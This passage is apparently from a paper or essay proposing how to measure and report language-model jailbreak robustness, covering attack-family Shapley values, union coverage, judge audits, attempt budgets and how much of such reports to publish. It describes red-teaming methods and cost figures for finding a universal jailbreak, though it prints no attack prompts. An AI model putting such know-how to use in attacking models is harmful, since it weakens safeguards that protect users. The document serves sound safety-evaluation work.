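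A family's Shapley value depends on how testers divide attacks into families. If two families break the same 20 of 100 requests, each gets 10 points. If testers list one of them as two families, its share rises to 13.3 points and the other's falls to 6.7. Giving one family more attempts than the rest also raises its share. Testers should publish their list of families before the test and use the same number of attempts for each family, or explain why they didn't use equal numbers.

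A developer could hold out an attack family that never works, or one similar to attacks in the training data, and report a gain near zero. An outside tester should therefore choose the held-out family and keep it secret until the model is final. Once the developer learns which family the tester used, the tester can't use it again for that developer's models.

Severity weights have the most direct effect. In the example above, lowering the weight on the ten dangerous requests from 10 to 5 would give weighted coverage of 50% on X and 59% on Y, which makes X safer again. The ranking changes at a weight of about 6. People who haven't seen the results should set the weights, and reports should always show the unweighted figures next to the weighted ones.

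### Running the evaluation

An evaluation that can produce these measures has eight steps. The first three should be complete before anyone sees a result from the final test.

1. Declare the attacker. State what access the attacker has, how many attempts they can make, whether they can recognise a useful answer, and what happens after repeated refusals. Define success for each type of harm. As Nguyen and colleagues point out, a harassing message may be harmful as soon as the model writes it, whereas instructions for a harmful activity may have to be correct and usable.
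2. List the attacks and families. Include every attack that testers tried in a pilot and dropped, with the reason. If an outside tester is holding a family back, say so without naming it.
3. Fix the budgets and the order. Count every response from the target as an attempt, even if several come back from a single call. Set the severity weights and the number of attempts for each attack, for the baseline and for the plain request.
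4. Repeat each cell of the success table. Run every attack at least twice on every request, starting again from the beginning each time. Several responses from one search share the same starting point and the same lucky or unlucky turns, so they aren't separate runs of the attack.
5. Keep the table for each request. Save every prompt, response, score and failed call in order, along with the version of the model and its settings.
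6. Audit the judge. Have people read responses that decide whether a request counts as broken, and a random sample of the rest. Report error rates for each attack family and correct the results if the errors are large enough to matter.
7. Report intervals. Redraw whole requests when calculating them, and include uncertainty about the judge.
8. Publish the success table with codes in place of requests and attacks, and without prompts or responses.

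It is worth the extra runs to send the plain request as many times as there are attempts in the portfolio. Nguyen and colleagues recommend this comparison for any attack that gets several tries, in addition to sending the plain request once. If repetition alone gets the model to comply, the report should state this, because blocking every attack in the portfolio wouldn't stop the model from complying with that request.

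Detailed records make it possible to correct mistakes later. If a report records every attempt, a reader who disagrees with its budget or order of attacks can recalculate the curve without running the model again. Chouldechova and colleagues had to run their own repeated-sampling experiments because the existing logs weren't detailed enough, and they found that the code published with papers often leaves out the ASR calculation.

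The judge audit should concentrate on the requests that are hardest to break, because false positives do the most damage there. Biroli checked responses that one judge had marked as harmful and another had not. On most requests, 11 of 90 were actually harmful, compared with only 2 of 97 on the 20 hardest. A tester who relied on the first judge alone could have counted all 20 as broken, based on verdicts that were almost always wrong. A random audit of all responses might have missed this, because these verdicts made up less than 0.1% of the total.

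Testers should also shuffle the rows of the published table. Many requests come from public sets, so anyone could match rows to requests if the table kept the original order. Each row can include a severity band, and each column a code for the attack's family. Columns for the baseline and the plain request would let readers recalculate all seven measures.

### Objections

The most practical objection is the number of attempts required. With 200 requests and 12 attacks that each need one response per attempt, running everything twice takes 4,800 attempts. Extending the three strongest attacks from two to 12 attempts per request adds 6,000, and sending the plain request 12 times adds another 2,400. That makes 13,200 attempts for each model, almost two thirds of which are for comparisons that most reports leave out.

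A total of 13,200 attempts is a lot for a small academic team but not for a frontier developer or a professional tester. The first stage of Timm and colleagues' search alone ran 1,500 jailbreaks on 40 requests, or 60,000 attempts per model. Running the baseline and the plain request on a random 50 of the 200 requests would cut the total to 6,900 but make the estimate of the gap less certain. Attacks that hold long conversations or search through many prompts would cost several times more, and human labelling would add to the cost.

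Maple and colleagues answer the same objection by arguing that researchers usually run several configurations anyway before choosing which one to report. In that case, publishing union coverage takes a little more analysis but no new runs. I find this convincing for attack papers but less so for the baseline, which few studies have run.

Testers can replace some attempts with prediction. SABER, a method developed by Feng and colleagues, uses two estimated parameters to predict success over many attempts. In a simulation with 159 requests, they found that the estimates were almost as precise with 50 attempts per request as with 1,000. The method also allows the number of attempts to vary by request, so testers could stop early on the easy ones. They can use it to extend the baseline to large budgets, but not to predict how much two attacks will overlap.

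Screening is a riskier way to save money. Timm and colleagues estimated that an attacker looking for a universal jailbreak for chemical weapons on Grok 4.5 would spend about $719 by testing every candidate fully, but $102 by first trying each on eight requests and dropping those that succeeded on fewer than four. Screening works well for finding the best single attack but not for measuring union coverage, because attacks with low ASRs can add a lot to it. On model Y, all four attacks would usually fail such a screen.

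A second objection is that a scorecard with seven measures is too long to use. The Security Cube framework proposed by Xu and colleagues is longer, with seven measures for attacks, three for defences and four for judges. With enough measures, almost any model will do well on at least one, and its developer can publicise that result.

I think this objection is largely right about the summary of a report but not about its appendix. Most readers don't need Shapley values or coverage after three patches. Those figures are mainly for the people fixing the model, and they take almost no work to calculate once the success table exists. A single combined score would be shorter, but it would assign each measure a fixed weight. In the two-model example, the choice of weights alone could determine which model ranked higher.

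Incentives are a more serious problem, because testers choose the attacks. Testers can make a model look safe by leaving out strong attacks. Without the two strongest attacks, union coverage on model Y would be 35% instead of 82%. Testers who want a high figure can add dozens of weak attacks, whose false positives would raise union coverage.

Publishing the list of attacks in advance helps, but a developer can still choose a weak list. A better solution would be a common core of attacks required in every report, with an outside tester adding private ones. Reports could then compare models on the core and state separately how much coverage the private attacks add. Somebody would have to maintain the core, since developers will train on it and its results will become less informative each year. Timm and colleagues similarly plan to revise their standard as attacks and defences change. No rule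 can force a developer to include an attack that only its own staff know about.

The last objection is that a detailed report could guide attackers. The danger comes mainly from naming the attacks, because knowing past success rates gave attackers a large advantage in the October study of GPT-5.2. A table that links named attacks to a named model would give them this information.

If the table used codes instead of names, readers could see how many requests each attack breaks and how much the attacks overlap without learning what the attacks are. Someone could identify a column by running known attacks on the model and comparing the results, but by then they would already know which attacks work. Readers need the names of broad attack families to understand the Shapley values, but attackers could use those names to narrow their search, so I would publish them only after the developer has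 had time to fix the problem.

Timm and colleagues produced two versions of their report. They shared the full version with developers before publication and offer it on request to government bodies, AI safety institutes, developers and established security researchers. The public version leaves out operational details, and at least one of its charts identifies jailbreak building blocks only by number. The same arrangement would suit a success table, with names and prompts only in the full version.

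Publishing a report carries some risk no matter what testers leave out, because attackers can use a ranking of models by robustness to choose which one to try. I think publication is still worth it, because attackers can find weak models by trying a few, while customers and regulators rarely have the means to run their own tests. The case for publishing is weaker when a serious flaw is known only to the testers and the developer hasn't fixed it.

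### A minimum version with three numbers

A tester who can't run the full protocol should report three numbers:

- the ASR of the best single attack with one attempt per request
- the share of requests that the best single attack breaks with as many attempts as the whole portfolio gets
- the union coverage of the portfolio

For model X, all three measures are 30%. For model Y, they are 25%, 25% and 82%. A report on Y could give them in one sentence: "The best attack broke 25% of 100 requests with either one or four attempts, while four different attacks with one attempt each together broke 82%."

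The same report should state the judge's error rate and who chose the attacks. With 12 attacks and 200 requests, running the portfolio once takes 2,400 attempts. Trying the best attack 11 more times on each request takes another 2,200, for a total of 4,600 plus a small pilot to choose that attack. Because rankings can change with the number of attempts, a tester with budget left should also try the runner-up 12 times on each request.

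I chose these three measures over coverage after patching because they are useful to readers who can't patch anything. They also help the developer decide where to start. If the second number is far above the first and close to the third, repeated attempts are the main danger, and limiting them should help. If the third number is far above the second, the model has several separate weaknesses, and the developer will need the success table to find them.
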